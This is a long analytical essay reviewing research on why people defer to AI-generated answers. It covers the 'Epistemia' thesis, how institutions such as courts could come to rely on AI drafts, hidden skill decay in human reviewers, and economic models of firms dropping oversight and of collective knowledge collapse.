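*Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge* (Granata, 2025) applies older ideas from sociology to AI. Karl Mannheim held that people's place in society shapes what they think. Granata extends this to AI systems, whose training data come from a selective historical record and whose objectives reflect the priorities of institutions. Robert Merton described the norms by which scientists certify one another's claims, including "organized skepticism", the practice of opening every claim to others' scrutiny. Granata takes from Bruno Latour the idea that authority comes from a whole network of people and tools. A model gains authority when people document where it came from, test it on different kinds of cases and make its failures easy to see. If an AI-assisted analysis misleads, Granata would ask which part of the network failed. For example,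 the data may have been unrepresentative, or reviewers may have skipped replication because the result was new.

Granata describes how AI systems ought to gain authority. He assumes that institutions can still enforce disclosure and verification. He also excludes proprietary platforms that forbid audits, naming OpenAI as an example, so his account omits many of the systems people use most.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) distinguishes epistemic authority from institutional advantage. *Epistemic authority* is a recognized standing to make claims that others are expected to defer to, and it requires grounds that justify the deference. *Institutional advantage* arises when market position or the power to grant credentials replaces those grounds without anyone recognizing it. The paper contrasts an open-source group, which earns standing by publishing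 code that anyone can audit, with a monopoly that locks users into software no outsider can inspect. It focuses on companies and regulators that tell users they are wrong to see a relationship in their conversations with a chatbot, but the distinction also applies to a chatbot's answers. People may defer to an AI-written risk score mainly because it appears in a patient's official record.

Solaroli and Garzonio treat trust in generative AI as a social and cultural process that depends on users' shifting expectations. Technical accounts of a model's parameters don't capture those expectations, so they would not fully explain this kind of deference.

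### The Epistemia thesis

One explanation of why people defer to chatbots in particular is "Epistemia", the substitution of plausible language for evaluation. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc trace Epistemia to a change in how people look things up. A search engine returns documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer. A user who reads only that answer may never learn that the sources disagreed.

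People also tend to treat fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker knows the subject, which works reasonably well in ordinary conversation. In a mock-trial study that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible, and later work found that people began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. A chatbot can produce fluent, confident prose whether or not its answer is right.

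The theory behind the thesis divides human judgement into seven stages and finds a "fault line" between people and language models at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. At the grounding stage, for example, a person can hear from the tone of voice that "say that again and see what happens" is a threat, while a model that receives only the transcript may miss it. At the metacognition stage, a person can withhold judgement, but a model, according to the theory, has to produce an answer. That claim is too strong, since chatbots sometimes say they don't know. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors reply that such a sentence is only more text. But it is still useful if the system is wrong more often when it expresses doubt.

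They also claim that Epistemia does not depend on error rates and becomes more dangerous as systems improve. The first claim is close to true by definition, because a reader can have no more grounds for believing a correct answer than a wrong one. The second is empirical. It requires people's confidence in these systems to grow faster than the systems' reliability, and testing it would mean measuring both.

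It is also unclear whether Epistemia is a fact about models or about their users. *Fault Lines* calls it an "architectural phenomenon", not a psychological quirk. But in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes it as "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". The difference affects the remedy, because teaching people to read chatbots more carefully might correct an error of interpretation but would not change the architecture.

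### How models and people judged news sources

The term comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), in which Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six language models the homepages of English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models, released between May 2024 and April 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Of 7,715 sites, 2,286 were active and received a usable answer from every model. The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose staff judge sites by written criteria such as how a site handles corrections and whether it discloses its owners.

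The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, with GPT-4o mini calling 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. A second rater, Media Bias/Fact Check, had rated 916 of the sites. The models' agreement with it often exceeded 90% at the extremes, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable. The medium-credibility results are hard to interpret because the models had only two labels, neither of which meant "medium".

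The models were also more likely to rate a reliable site as unreliable if it leaned right than if it leaned left or was centrist. Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects the training data rather than a partisan preference. Extremist rhetoric and misinformation may occur together in that data, leading the models to confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words.

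To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers asked them for keywords. The models associated reliable sites with terms like "local news" and unreliable ones with "deep state" and the names of politicians. They could classify sites with little or nothing from the page itself. When the researchers gave them only a site's web address, Gemini's F-score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77.

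Loru and colleagues think the models rely on word associations rather than reasoning about evidence. The web-address result fits that explanation, but it could also mean that the models judged each site by its reputation, using what they had absorbed about its name. People usually do much the same when asked about a famous newspaper, answering from its reputation without reading its corrections policy.

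Loru and colleagues had models and non-expert participants (50, according to Scientific American) follow the same procedure of selecting criteria, retrieving content from the site and justifying a rating. People and models favoured different criteria. Quattrociocchi reports that people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of wording.

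The comparison shows that people and models give different reasons, which doesn't establish that they judge differently. A model's explanation can be unrelated to why its answer is right, as in the jacobi-2d case, and people also make up reasons afterwards. The comparison is even weaker as a test of Epistemia, which is supposed to happen when someone reads a model's answer and accepts it. The participants rated the sites themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how anyone responds to a model's verdict.

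In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) used a preregistered randomized experiment to measure how fact-checks from a popular language model affected people's belief in political headlines. The model correctly identified most of the false headlines, but its checks did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. This doesn't prove that readers had stopped evaluating the headlines, because it can be reasonable to follow a source that is usually right.

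Readers also can't count on a text's style to show that a machine wrote it. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 participants, who rated separately whether a person or a machine had written each text and whether it was legitimate or fake. The participants could not reliably tell machine-written from human-written text, even when the model was small. Those who reported more expertise in the subject judged more accurately. The correlation was modest (0.35, accounting for about 12% of the variation), but it suggests that knowing the subject still helps.

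### The reply that people don't judge alone

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it depends on an unfair comparison. A language model, considered without its search tools, its users or the organization that decides what to do with its output, is set against a person with a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that correct her mistakes. They argue that much of the contrast comes from this setup.

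They also think the thesis idealizes people. People mistake correlations for causes, express more confidence than they should and draw conclusions from thin evidence. Human knowledge is often reliable because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch these failings. A telescope doesn't perceive anything and a database has no personal memories, yet both contribute to knowledge when people control how they use them.

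In their best example, two clinicians use the same language model. One asks it a question directly. The other uses it through a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires her to verify and countersign each statement before it enters the medical record. The second clinician is clearly better able to tell whether the answer is right, even though the model is the same.

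This seems to refute the claim that Epistemia is a matter of architecture. If the same model leads to unexamined belief in one clinic but not in another, some difference between the clinics must affect the outcome. Both sides still accept the more modest claims that people can mistake a fluent answer for a checked one, and that this can happen even when the answer is true.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors had anticipated part of the reply, calling retrieval and similar tools "partial mitigations" and warning that they can make Epistemia worse by making answers more persuasive. Cabitza and Colombo answer that this verdict comes from looking only inside the model. They are right that better tools can improve a practice without giving the model beliefs, but a clinician with 40 statements to countersign before lunch may sign them all without reading the guideline. Cabitza and Colombo themselves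 warn against "decorative citations", which look like evidence but don't let the reader check how a source supports a claim.

Cabitza and Colombo also describe how the misplaced authority comes about. Designers first present a plausible continuation as if it were the end of an inquiry, which the two call *eikotic closure*, from a Greek word for "likely". In the second step, *algorithmic authority*, users and institutions credit the answer because of the system that produced it, where it appears or how well it is written. This explains deference better than the seven fault lines do because it includes the people who defer. Cabitza and Colombo's reply also raises a new worry, since if institutions make fallible people reliable, that reliability depends on whether the institutions keep correcting errors once AI does part of the work.

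### Changing one's mind, alone and in groups

Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that AI can make it harder for people to give up mistaken beliefs. *Epistemic agency* is the control people have over their beliefs, including how they form and revise them. In an example Coeckelbergh borrows from the philosopher Patrick Bondy, Claire grows up in a racist environment, comes to believe that white people are superior, and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this.

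Coeckelbergh describes three obstacles that AI could put in Claire's way. A political manipulator could use it to profile her and target her with propaganda. Search engines and social media could enclose her in an *epistemic bubble*, where she doesn't meet opposing views, or in an *echo chamber*, where people have taught her to distrust outsiders. And AI could make statistical knowledge the default. If a system shows Claire that skin colour correlates with success in her society, she may take this as support for her belief, though the correlation doesn't show that white people are superior.

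Claire is still free to revise her belief, but her surroundings make it less likely that she will. Coeckelbergh compares this to a nudge, such as a supermarket placing organic food where shoppers will see it first. He thinks this matters for responsibility too, since it is doubtful whether people are responsible for beliefs they formed under influences beyond their control.

The argument shows how AI could obstruct revision, but not that it does so on balance. Claire could also ask a chatbot for the evidence against her view, which she might find easier than asking a neighbour. Much would depend on whether the chatbot gave her that evidence or agreed with whatever she hinted at. The first two obstacles are mainly about social media feeds, so they are a poor guide to what happens when someone asks a language model a direct question.

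Even if Claire's own judgement is weak, people around her may know better. Hila (2024) develops this point in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* into a theory of *collective justification*, on which the reasons for a group's beliefs are spread across its members. A member has *reflective knowledge* of something if she understands why it is true. If she doesn't, she should at least keep evaluating whether her sources are reliable. Hila holds that people have a duty, within their own fields, both to understand why things are true and to evaluate their sources. The group also needs reliable ways to pass conclusions to members who don't have the reasons.

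According to Hila, language models can pass on information whose basis someone else established, but they don't hold the reasons themselves. A reliable source, however, gives people less incentive to understand things. If enough people stop trying, the group produces less of the reflective knowledge it was sharing.

A group could lose much of its understanding of a subject before it had no one left to ask. Suppose a hospital has 20 pharmacists, each with an independent 30% chance of being able to explain why two drugs must not be combined. The chance that at least one can explain it is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. If each pharmacist's chance falls to 10%, the chance that at least one can explain it is still 88%, but at 2% it is only 33%. These results are probably too high because they assume independence, and pharmacists who trained with the same AI system would probably have gaps in the same places.

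Hila claims that only reflective justification produces knowledge, which a reliabilist would deny, but the worry doesn't depend on this claim. Even a group that relies on track records needs some members who understand the subject well enough to notice when a source starts to go wrong. The claim that models only transmit what people have already established is also open to doubt, since a program like AlphaGeometry can derive a proof that nobody had written down. People would still have to read the proof for anyone in the group to understand it.

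### How a court could come to defer to its own drafts

Together, these accounts suggest a series of steps by which an institution could hand authority to an AI system without deciding to. A court is a good place to trace these steps because judges have to give their reasons in writing.

The sequence begins when AI output enters the workflow. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) documents this step in courts, which are increasingly using and testing language models around the world. It describes an emerging practice that it calls "simulated judgments", in which language models help write judicial opinions while the human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility.

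The next step, in which the court cuts back on checking because errors are rare, is conjecture. Suppose a clerk needs an hour to check each of 1,000 drafts and catches every serious error. If 50 drafts contain one, each error found takes 20 hours of checking. If an upgrade reduces the number to 5, each error found takes 200 hours. Whether that is too much depends on what an error does to the people in the case, but the court may not consider that harm when it budgets the clerk's hours.

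The court also learns its error rate by checking drafts. If the clerk now checks a random 50 drafts in 1,000 and the rate later rises from 0.5% to 2%, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the sample contains no faulty draft. The court could then keep citing the 0.5% rate, which was true of an older system.

The people able to check might then leave, or new staff might never learn how, but this too is conjecture. A court that needs less checking can hire fewer clerks, and those it hires may work from AI drafts without having written many opinions. Experiments and workplace studies can test whether individuals lose skill this way, but that is a separate question. The court could lose its ability to check even if nobody's skill declined, because experienced clerks retired and nobody replaced them. The judge would still sign every opinion, so the formal responsibility that Akdemir and colleagues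 describe would look the same from outside.

In the last step, the court uses the AI's output as the standard for judging people. Researchers are discussing a similar use of AI to judge software. To test search engines, they need judgements about which documents are relevant to a query. In TREC, a long-running evaluation programme, human assessors have traditionally supplied these. Participants in a 2024 workshop used language models to reproduce such judgements. In a keynote there, later published as *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2025) advised against using models for this purpose.

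If a model judges 95 of 100 documents correctly and its judgements become the answer key, an assessor who gets all 100 right will score 95, while an exact copy of the model will score 100. A court would make the same mistake if it ranked its judges by how seldom they departed from the AI's draft, since the judge who caught the most errors would look the least accurate. Soboroff's warning concerns the testing of search systems, and applying it to courts and their staff remains conjecture.

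Courts have some protection against this sequence because the losing side has a strong interest in finding mistakes and can often appeal. Cabitza and Colombo have this kind of correcting institution in mind, and it should expose many errors that a clerk no longer looks for. It would work less well if the lawyers and appeal judges relied on similar models that tended to miss the same errors. Hospital records and internal company reports usually have no opposing side, so the sequence could go further there before anyone objected.

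Researchers could test much of this with records that institutions may already keep, such as how many hours staff spend on review, how many people are qualified to do it and how often they overrule the system. They would need to follow the same institution for several years. Granata calls for long-term studies of this kind and describes his own article as a "programmatic map" rather than a "census of practice".

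## Theories and models of why a decline in judgement goes unnoticed

A court can lose its ability to check AI drafts because its experienced clerks retire. The clerks who stay may also get worse at checking without knowing it. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have each made part of the case that this happens, but their arguments don't measure it.

### The argument from practice

In 2024 the psychologist Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued that people lose a skill when they stop practising it, and that they can stop practising part of a task while still doing the task. Their examples were radiologists and surgeons. If an AI assistant marks the suspicious region of each scan, a radiologist reads as many scans as before but no longer searches them. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to damage skills more than older automation did because it takes over recognizing patterns and weighing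 possibilities, and mental skills tend to fade faster than physical ones. They cite a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues of pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then flown mostly on autopilot. The pilots' manual control was rusty but largely intact. They did much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next.

The loss of skill stays hidden because the person is still working. A pianist who hasn't played for five years knows she is out of practice, but a surgeon with an AI assistant operates successfully every week, so she has no obvious reason to doubt her skills. She never sees how she would have done alone. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) describes the same false impression of being in practice among professional writers. It adds that professionals often play down how much skill they have lost,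 so asking them is a poor way to measure the loss.

In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on what AI assistants do to their users' skills, so they offered their argument as a prediction to test. It depends on at least five assumptions:

1. The assistant takes over the part of the work that kept the skill alive. A radiologist who commits to her own reading before she sees the AI's is still practising.
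2. The skill fades fast enough to matter. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies of skill loss through disuse, but it also notes that some highly trained experts keep their skills despite constant tool use. Abacus experts, for instance, retain a mental substitute for the abacus.
3. Results with the assistant stay good, or its failures don't come to light.
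4. The performer judges her own skill by those results. She may have better evidence, such as how she coped on the day the system was down.
5. People still need the unaided skill, because the AI sometimes fails on cases that matter.

The first three are fairly plausible for some jobs and not for others. The claim that the decline goes unnoticed depends mostly on the fourth, which is also the hardest to settle by reasoning alone. Macnamara and colleagues say only that experts may be unaware of the decline.

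### How a good record can hide a falling catch rate

The third assumption is less demanding than it looks, because, as noted earlier, a better AI system can make up for a reviewer who catches less. If the reviewer never rejects a right answer,

errors that get through = (AI error rate) × (1 − catch rate)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses the same relation in a model of paid reviewers, where the final answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it.

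In an example with invented numbers, the AI's accuracy on familiar cases rises from 90% to 98% over a few years, while the share of its errors that the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 20%. On unfamiliar cases, the AI is right half the time, both at the start and at the end.

| | AI accuracy | Catch rate | Errors that get through | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases, before | 90% | 80% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
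| Familiar cases, after | 98% | 20% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Unfamiliar cases, before | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar cases, after | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Final accuracy on familiar cases has risen slightly. It could not have fallen below its old level, however few errors the reviewer caught, because the AI alone is right 98% of the time. Accuracy would have been 99.6% if she had kept her old catch rate, but nobody in the office sees that figure.

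The reviewer's own experience is no more informative. She used to catch 8 errors in every 100 answers and now catches 0.4. She would expect to catch fewer because the system has improved, but if she still caught the same share of errors as before, she would have found 1.6. She can't tell whether 0.4 is too few without knowing how many errors there were, including the ones she missed.

The damage appears on unfamiliar cases, where four times as many errors get through. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) hypothesizes more generally that reliance on AI may leave performance acceptable while tasks stay familiar but harm it when they change. With the numbers above, the new arrangement lets through more errors overall once only about 1.3% of cases are unfamiliar.

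That figure assumes that the reviewer's catch rate is the same on both kinds of case. A strange case might make her more careful and raise the rate, or might be harder to judge and lower it further. The example also assumes that her catch rate falls as the AI improves, which has some support. The HBS AI Institute, summarizing Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, warns that the joint performance of people and AI may not keep pace with the AI's accuracy. But a fall in her catch rate could come from lost attention as easily as from lost skill, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

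### Using one's judgement to check one's judgement

If the reviewer wonders whether her judgement has declined and rechecks some answers she approved, they will probably still look right, because she is likely to miss the same errors again.

Philosophers discuss this difficulty in terms of *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well a person is assessing her evidence. In a standard example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is flying at an altitude where she may well be short of oxygen. Oxygen shortage impairs reasoning but can leave people feeling perfectly clear-headed. She rechecks the calculation and it looks right, but she would expect it to look right even if it were wrong. Nothing about the fuel or the distance has changed, yet it seems reckless for her to stay as confident as she was.

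Some philosophers, including David Christensen, hold that a pilot who learns she may be short of oxygen should become less confident in her fuel calculations, even if they are correct. Others answer that correct calculations still support their conclusion, and that doubts about the pilot don't change the fuel gauge reading. The dispute matters less in practice than in theory, because both sides can advise her to put on an oxygen mask before she decides.

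Andy Egan and Adam Elga, in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), distinguish *unreliable* faculties, whose verdicts hardly track the truth, from *anti-reliable* ones, whose verdicts tend to be wrong. A walker who learns that her sense of direction is worthless should ignore it. If she learns that it usually points the wrong way, she should do the opposite of what it suggests. Egan and Elga argue that there are limits to how mistaken a person can reasonably think her current beliefs are. Once she accepts that they are mostly false, she has reason to change them, and then they are no longer her beliefs. This limits what she can consistently believe about herself, but it doesn't limit how wrong she can be.

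The reviewer's judgement has become unreliable. On familiar cases, her approval used to cut the chance that an answer was wrong from 10% to about 2.2%, and now cuts it from 2% to 1.6%. On unfamiliar cases, it used to cut the chance from 50% to 17%, and now cuts it only to 44%. If she knew this, she should treat an answer she has approved almost as if nobody had looked at it. She couldn't repair her verdicts by reversing them, because her approval still makes an answer slightly less likely to be wrong.

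But the pilot has an altimeter, which works whether or not the pilot is thinking clearly, and the reviewer usually has nothing like it. A general argument such as Macnamara's gives the reviewer a reason to check her own judgement, but she can't work out from it how far her confidence should fall.

A colleague can test a reviewer's judgement by planting errors in the AI's answers. A reviewer who catches 80% of such errors would find 16 out of 20 on average and almost never as few as 4, so if she finds only 4, something is wrong. Testing her on the AI's own errors would take much longer. An AI that makes two errors per 100 answers makes about 20 in 1,000, and someone else would have to find them all independently to count how many she missed.

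A test like this shows how often she misses errors but not which of her past approvals were mistaken, and it doesn't restore the skill. It also works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, so somebody must still know what real ones look like. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes a company whose accountants had relied for years on rule-based software, with no machine learning, to track fixed assets. The company learned that their expertise had eroded only when a client found errors in reports they had prepared by hand. By then the accountants couldn't fix the errors, and the company had to hire the software's supplier to do it.

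*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by having experts defer to an AI system only provisionally and stay active enough to notice reasons against its output, such as a case outside the system's field. This would keep their skills in use. The advice is good for experts whose judgement is still sound, but those whose judgement has slipped may no longer notice such reasons reliably, so they would need the planted errors too.

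A healthy frog tries to get out of slowly heated water when it becomes uncomfortably warm, contrary to the proverb that Schneider applies to chatbots. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported that a frog stayed in the water if he had first removed its brain. His frog is a better analogy for the reviewer's predicament, because it had lost the organ it needed to notice the heat.

### Why a firm might let expertise fade

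Noticing the decline may not be enough to stop it. *Use it or Slowly Lose it*, a working paper by Alva Taylor, Robert Shumsky and James Siderius, presents a formal model of firms whose workers use AI. Taylor and Shumsky explain it in *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a Tuck School of Business podcast episode. In the model, the firm wants correct output, and the worker decides whether to examine what the AI produces or just pass it along. Examining it takes effort but maintains the skill needed to do so. Without that practice the skill decays, and it decays faster for complex tasks. The worker doesn't bear the full cost of a mistake, so the firm has to pay her to stay engaged.

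In this model, workers are tempted to accept an AI's output without checking it when the AI is fairly good but not perfect. They know that they must check a bad system, and a perfect one needs no checking. Shumsky says that in this middle range a better AI can even reduce the firm's profits, because the firm must spend more to keep workers attentive.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Checking one answer costs the worker $1 worth of effort, and she catches 80% of errors. The firm loses $1,000 on every wrong answer and pays a bonus for every right one. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by (AI error rate) × 0.8, so she checks only if

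bonus ≥ $1 / (AI error rate × 0.8)

| AI error rate | Bonus needed | Firm's cost per answer with checking | Firm's cost per answer without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6.25 | $46.00 | $200 |
| 10% | $12.50 | $32.25 | $100 |
| 5% | $25.00 | $34.75 | $50 |
| 2% | $62.50 | $66.25 | $20 |

When the AI's error rate drops from 10% to 5%, the firm's total cost, including bonuses and errors, rises from $32.25 to $34.75, because it takes larger bonuses to make looking for rarer errors worthwhile. At 2%, the firm is better off giving up on checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* credits Bastani and Cachon (2025) with a general form of this result, which holds under certain payment schemes.

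Skill decay then makes the decision to stop checking hard to reverse. Suppose the firm stops paying for checks, its workers' catch rate falls to 20%, and a change in the business pushes the AI's error rate back up to 10%. The bonus needed is now $50, and checking costs the firm $126 per answer, compared with $100 for not checking. Checking was much better at this error rate before the workers' skills declined. To make it worthwhile again, the firm would have to retrain its staff or hire new ones.

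Taylor and Shumsky report that the outcome depends on the task. A call centre, where each answer is worth little and the skill is simple, may rely on AI with hardly any oversight. Where errors have very serious consequences, as in health care, firms have strong reasons to maintain expertise. For complex tasks, firms tend towards one of two extremes: mostly non-experts who rely on the AI, or highly skilled experts who stay fully engaged. Surprisingly, making a skill easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because people expect to catch up later.

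The model's main simplification is that it represents every motive as money. The podcast's host objected that he checks AI output because a published mistake would embarrass him. Shumsky replied that the host suffers the consequences of his own errors, while employees in a large organization often don't. That is a fair answer, but pride or fear of losing a licence also leads many professionals to check, and the model probably exaggerates how quickly they would stop. Taylor adds that better AI will not end the problem, since people will apply it to harder tasks. This forecast is plausible, but the model doesn't establish it.

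*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a related problem, in which workers have to take over when the AI fails. The firm chooses how much ordinary work to route through them rather than leave to the AI alone. Routing more work through them slows their loss of skill and can even build it, which helps when they later have to do the task on their own.

Even perfect foresight may not help. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume a decision-maker who knows exactly how fast a worker's skill will erode. A worker with skill S gives a share u of her work to AI, and her output is

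output = (1 − u) × S + (α + βS − γu) × u

Here α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, β is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill, and γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful. Skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κ × [S̄ × (1 − u) − S]

where S̄ is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. If u stays constant, skill settles at S̄ × (1 − u), so an analyst who gives half her work to AI ends up at half her potential.

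Caosun and Aral plot one case with κ = 0.3, γ = 1, S̄ = 1, an AI equally useful to everyone (β = 1) and a decision-maker who discounts the future at a rate of 0.1. If α = 1, their formulas imply that the best policy gives the AI 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises by 11%, then falls as skill declines and settles 1.6% below its starting level. If the unit of time is a year, output stays above its old level for almost seven years. During that time, a manager who compared each year's output with that of the last year before AI would see an improvement, even though the worker's skill had been falling since the first day.

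The decision-maker in this example foresees the loss and accepts it, because the early gains outweigh it. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where the worker ends up worse off than if nobody had adopted the AI. This can happen when a manager cares about the next few quarters and the worker has a long career ahead of her, or when her skill is valuable to her outside the job.

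However, their rule for skill seems too harsh, because it implies that someone who gives all her work to AI eventually loses all of the skill. That doesn't fit the pilots who could still handle the controls after years of autopilot. If some skill always remained, the long-run losses would be smaller and might disappear when AI use is light.

### Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar on knowledge collapse

A whole community can also lose knowledge through choices that make sense for each member. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug can repair her own system, and she helps many others if she explains the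 bug on a public forum. Almost all of her reward comes from the repair, so if an AI system gives her the repair, she loses her main reason to investigate and nobody writes the explanation.

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and technologies appear. The model measures the stock of it by its precision X, which is high when people's uncertainty is low. From one generation to the next,

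1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + new) + Σ²

where "new" is the precision that everyone's learning adds and Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime. If Σ² is 0.1 and each generation adds 5, the stock holds steady at 5. If people halve their contribution to 2.5 and keep it there, the stock falls to about 3.9 and stops. In the model they don't keep it there. With less general knowledge, learning about one's own case is less useful, so people make less effort and the stock falls again.

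Whether the fall ever stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The *elasticity* of effort is the percentage by which people change their effort when its payoff changes by 1%. Knowledge can collapse completely if the elasticity is above 4, which is high. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% drop in the payoff makes people cut their effort by about a third (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). Above 4, there can be a tipping point even without AI, where a community loses all its general knowledge unless it starts with enough. More accurate AI raises the amount a community needs to start with, and if the AI is accurate enough, every community loses its general knowledge.

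At an elasticity below 4, a given AI system doesn't lead to total collapse, but general knowledge still shrinks as the system's advice improves. Under a further technical condition, people are worse off in the long run once accuracy passes a certain level. These results are probably more relevant than the collapse result because they don't depend on such extreme behaviour.

People in this model misjudge nothing. They know how accurate the AI is, and each does what is best for them. Their decisions may well be better at first. They let the common stock shrink because no single person's effort makes a visible difference to it. Macnamara's surgeon might change her habits if she saw her real unaided performance, but a warning would not change what these people do, because they already have all the relevant facts.

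Acemoglu and colleagues propose regulation that deliberately makes the AI's recommendations less accurate. If the stock of knowledge has fallen too far, they would first halt the recommendations temporarily. Today's patients would get worse advice for the sake of later ones. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls this remedy politically infeasible, and a health minister would probably find it hard to defend. The paper prefers better pooling of validated human knowledge, which also follows from Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where larger and better-connected communities are always better off. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, which published the working paper, adds that mandatory training limits the loss by making a profession's learning less sensitive to incentives.

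Critics have reasonably questioned several of the model's assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse result depends. It also objects to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it still shrinks as AI advice improves. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Older people who keep learning and teaching for reasons of their own would add a steady flow of knowledge, which would work in the equations much like the flow from AI. This would rule out a total collapse but could still leave a community with very little knowledge.

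The assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge deserves at least as much scrutiny. A patient who receives the right drug gets better even if she knows nothing about her disease. If specific knowledge had even a small value of its own, people would always have some reason to make an effort, and that effort would keep general knowledge above zero, though how far above would again depend on numbers that nobody has.

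*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites as evidence a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum. The model would predict this decline, but one would also expect it if programmers now get routine answers elsewhere and the forum has lost mainly the questions that added little.

### The case for letting some skills go

Some declines in skill are not worth preventing. Macnamara and colleagues acknowledge that if AI becomes nearly perfect at a task, people may not need to be able to do it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a long history of similar alarms about earlier technologies. Socrates worries in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful, and teachers once worried about pocket calculators. With calculators, it seems that people did get worse at mental arithmetic and that it mattered very little, although the usual lesson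 drawn from this history is that the alarms were false.

Forgetting how to do arithmetic by hand mattered little once people had calculators, partly because calculators hardly ever fail and partly because people kept enough number sense to notice when they had pressed the wrong key. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a $40,000 bill for dinner for two is wrong. Losing the ability to produce an answer is much safer than losing the ability to recognize a bad one, but it isn't clear how far people can keep recognizing bad answers once they can't produce their own. A restaurant critic can judge food without being able to cook, but a programmer who no longer writes code may find it hard to see what is wrong with someone else's.

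The catch-rate example can also support letting a skill decline. If fewer than 1 in 76 cases are unfamiliar, the reviewer who catches 20% of errors and her better AI system let fewer mistakes through than the old pair. Accepting the decline could be reasonable for an office that sorts routine invoices, but probably not for a hospital, where the unfamiliar cases may be the most dangerous.

People may also use the time they save to learn something else. A radiologist who no longer measures tumours by hand could spend the time on rare diseases or on talking to patients. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in describing the optimistic view that AI lets people direct their attention where it matters most. But the gain depends on who decides how the time is used, and a hospital might give the radiologist more scans instead.

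Cash, Kelly, Macnamara and colleagues expect any damage to stay fairly narrow (*Is AI making us stupid?*, 2026). They distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory. Training programmes meant to strengthen basic abilities mostly improve performance only on the trained task, which suggests that these abilities are hard to change. By the same reasoning, a person who lets an AI do her arithmetic should get worse at arithmetic without becoming less intelligent in general. But an ability that is hard to raise might still be easy to lower. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, and they leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

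They also think that the way people use AI matters a lot. A student can have it submit the answer, explain the answer, or only suggest how to begin, and she practises more in the last case than in the first. This bears on Macnamara's first assumption, which users and employers can do something about. Users and employers can also choose which skills to drop, but only if they know which ones are fading. A hospital that decides to stop teaching every radiologist to measure tumours can keep a few who still do it and test them each year. If the skill fades unnoticed, the hospital may have nobody left who could set the test.

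## Experiments on how people perform after AI help is withdrawn

The theories of hidden skill loss all assume that people who hand work to AI do worse when they have to manage without it. Experimenters can check this directly by choosing at random who gets access to AI, letting everyone work on the same kind of problem, then taking the AI away and giving everyone the same test.

### What a lower score can mean

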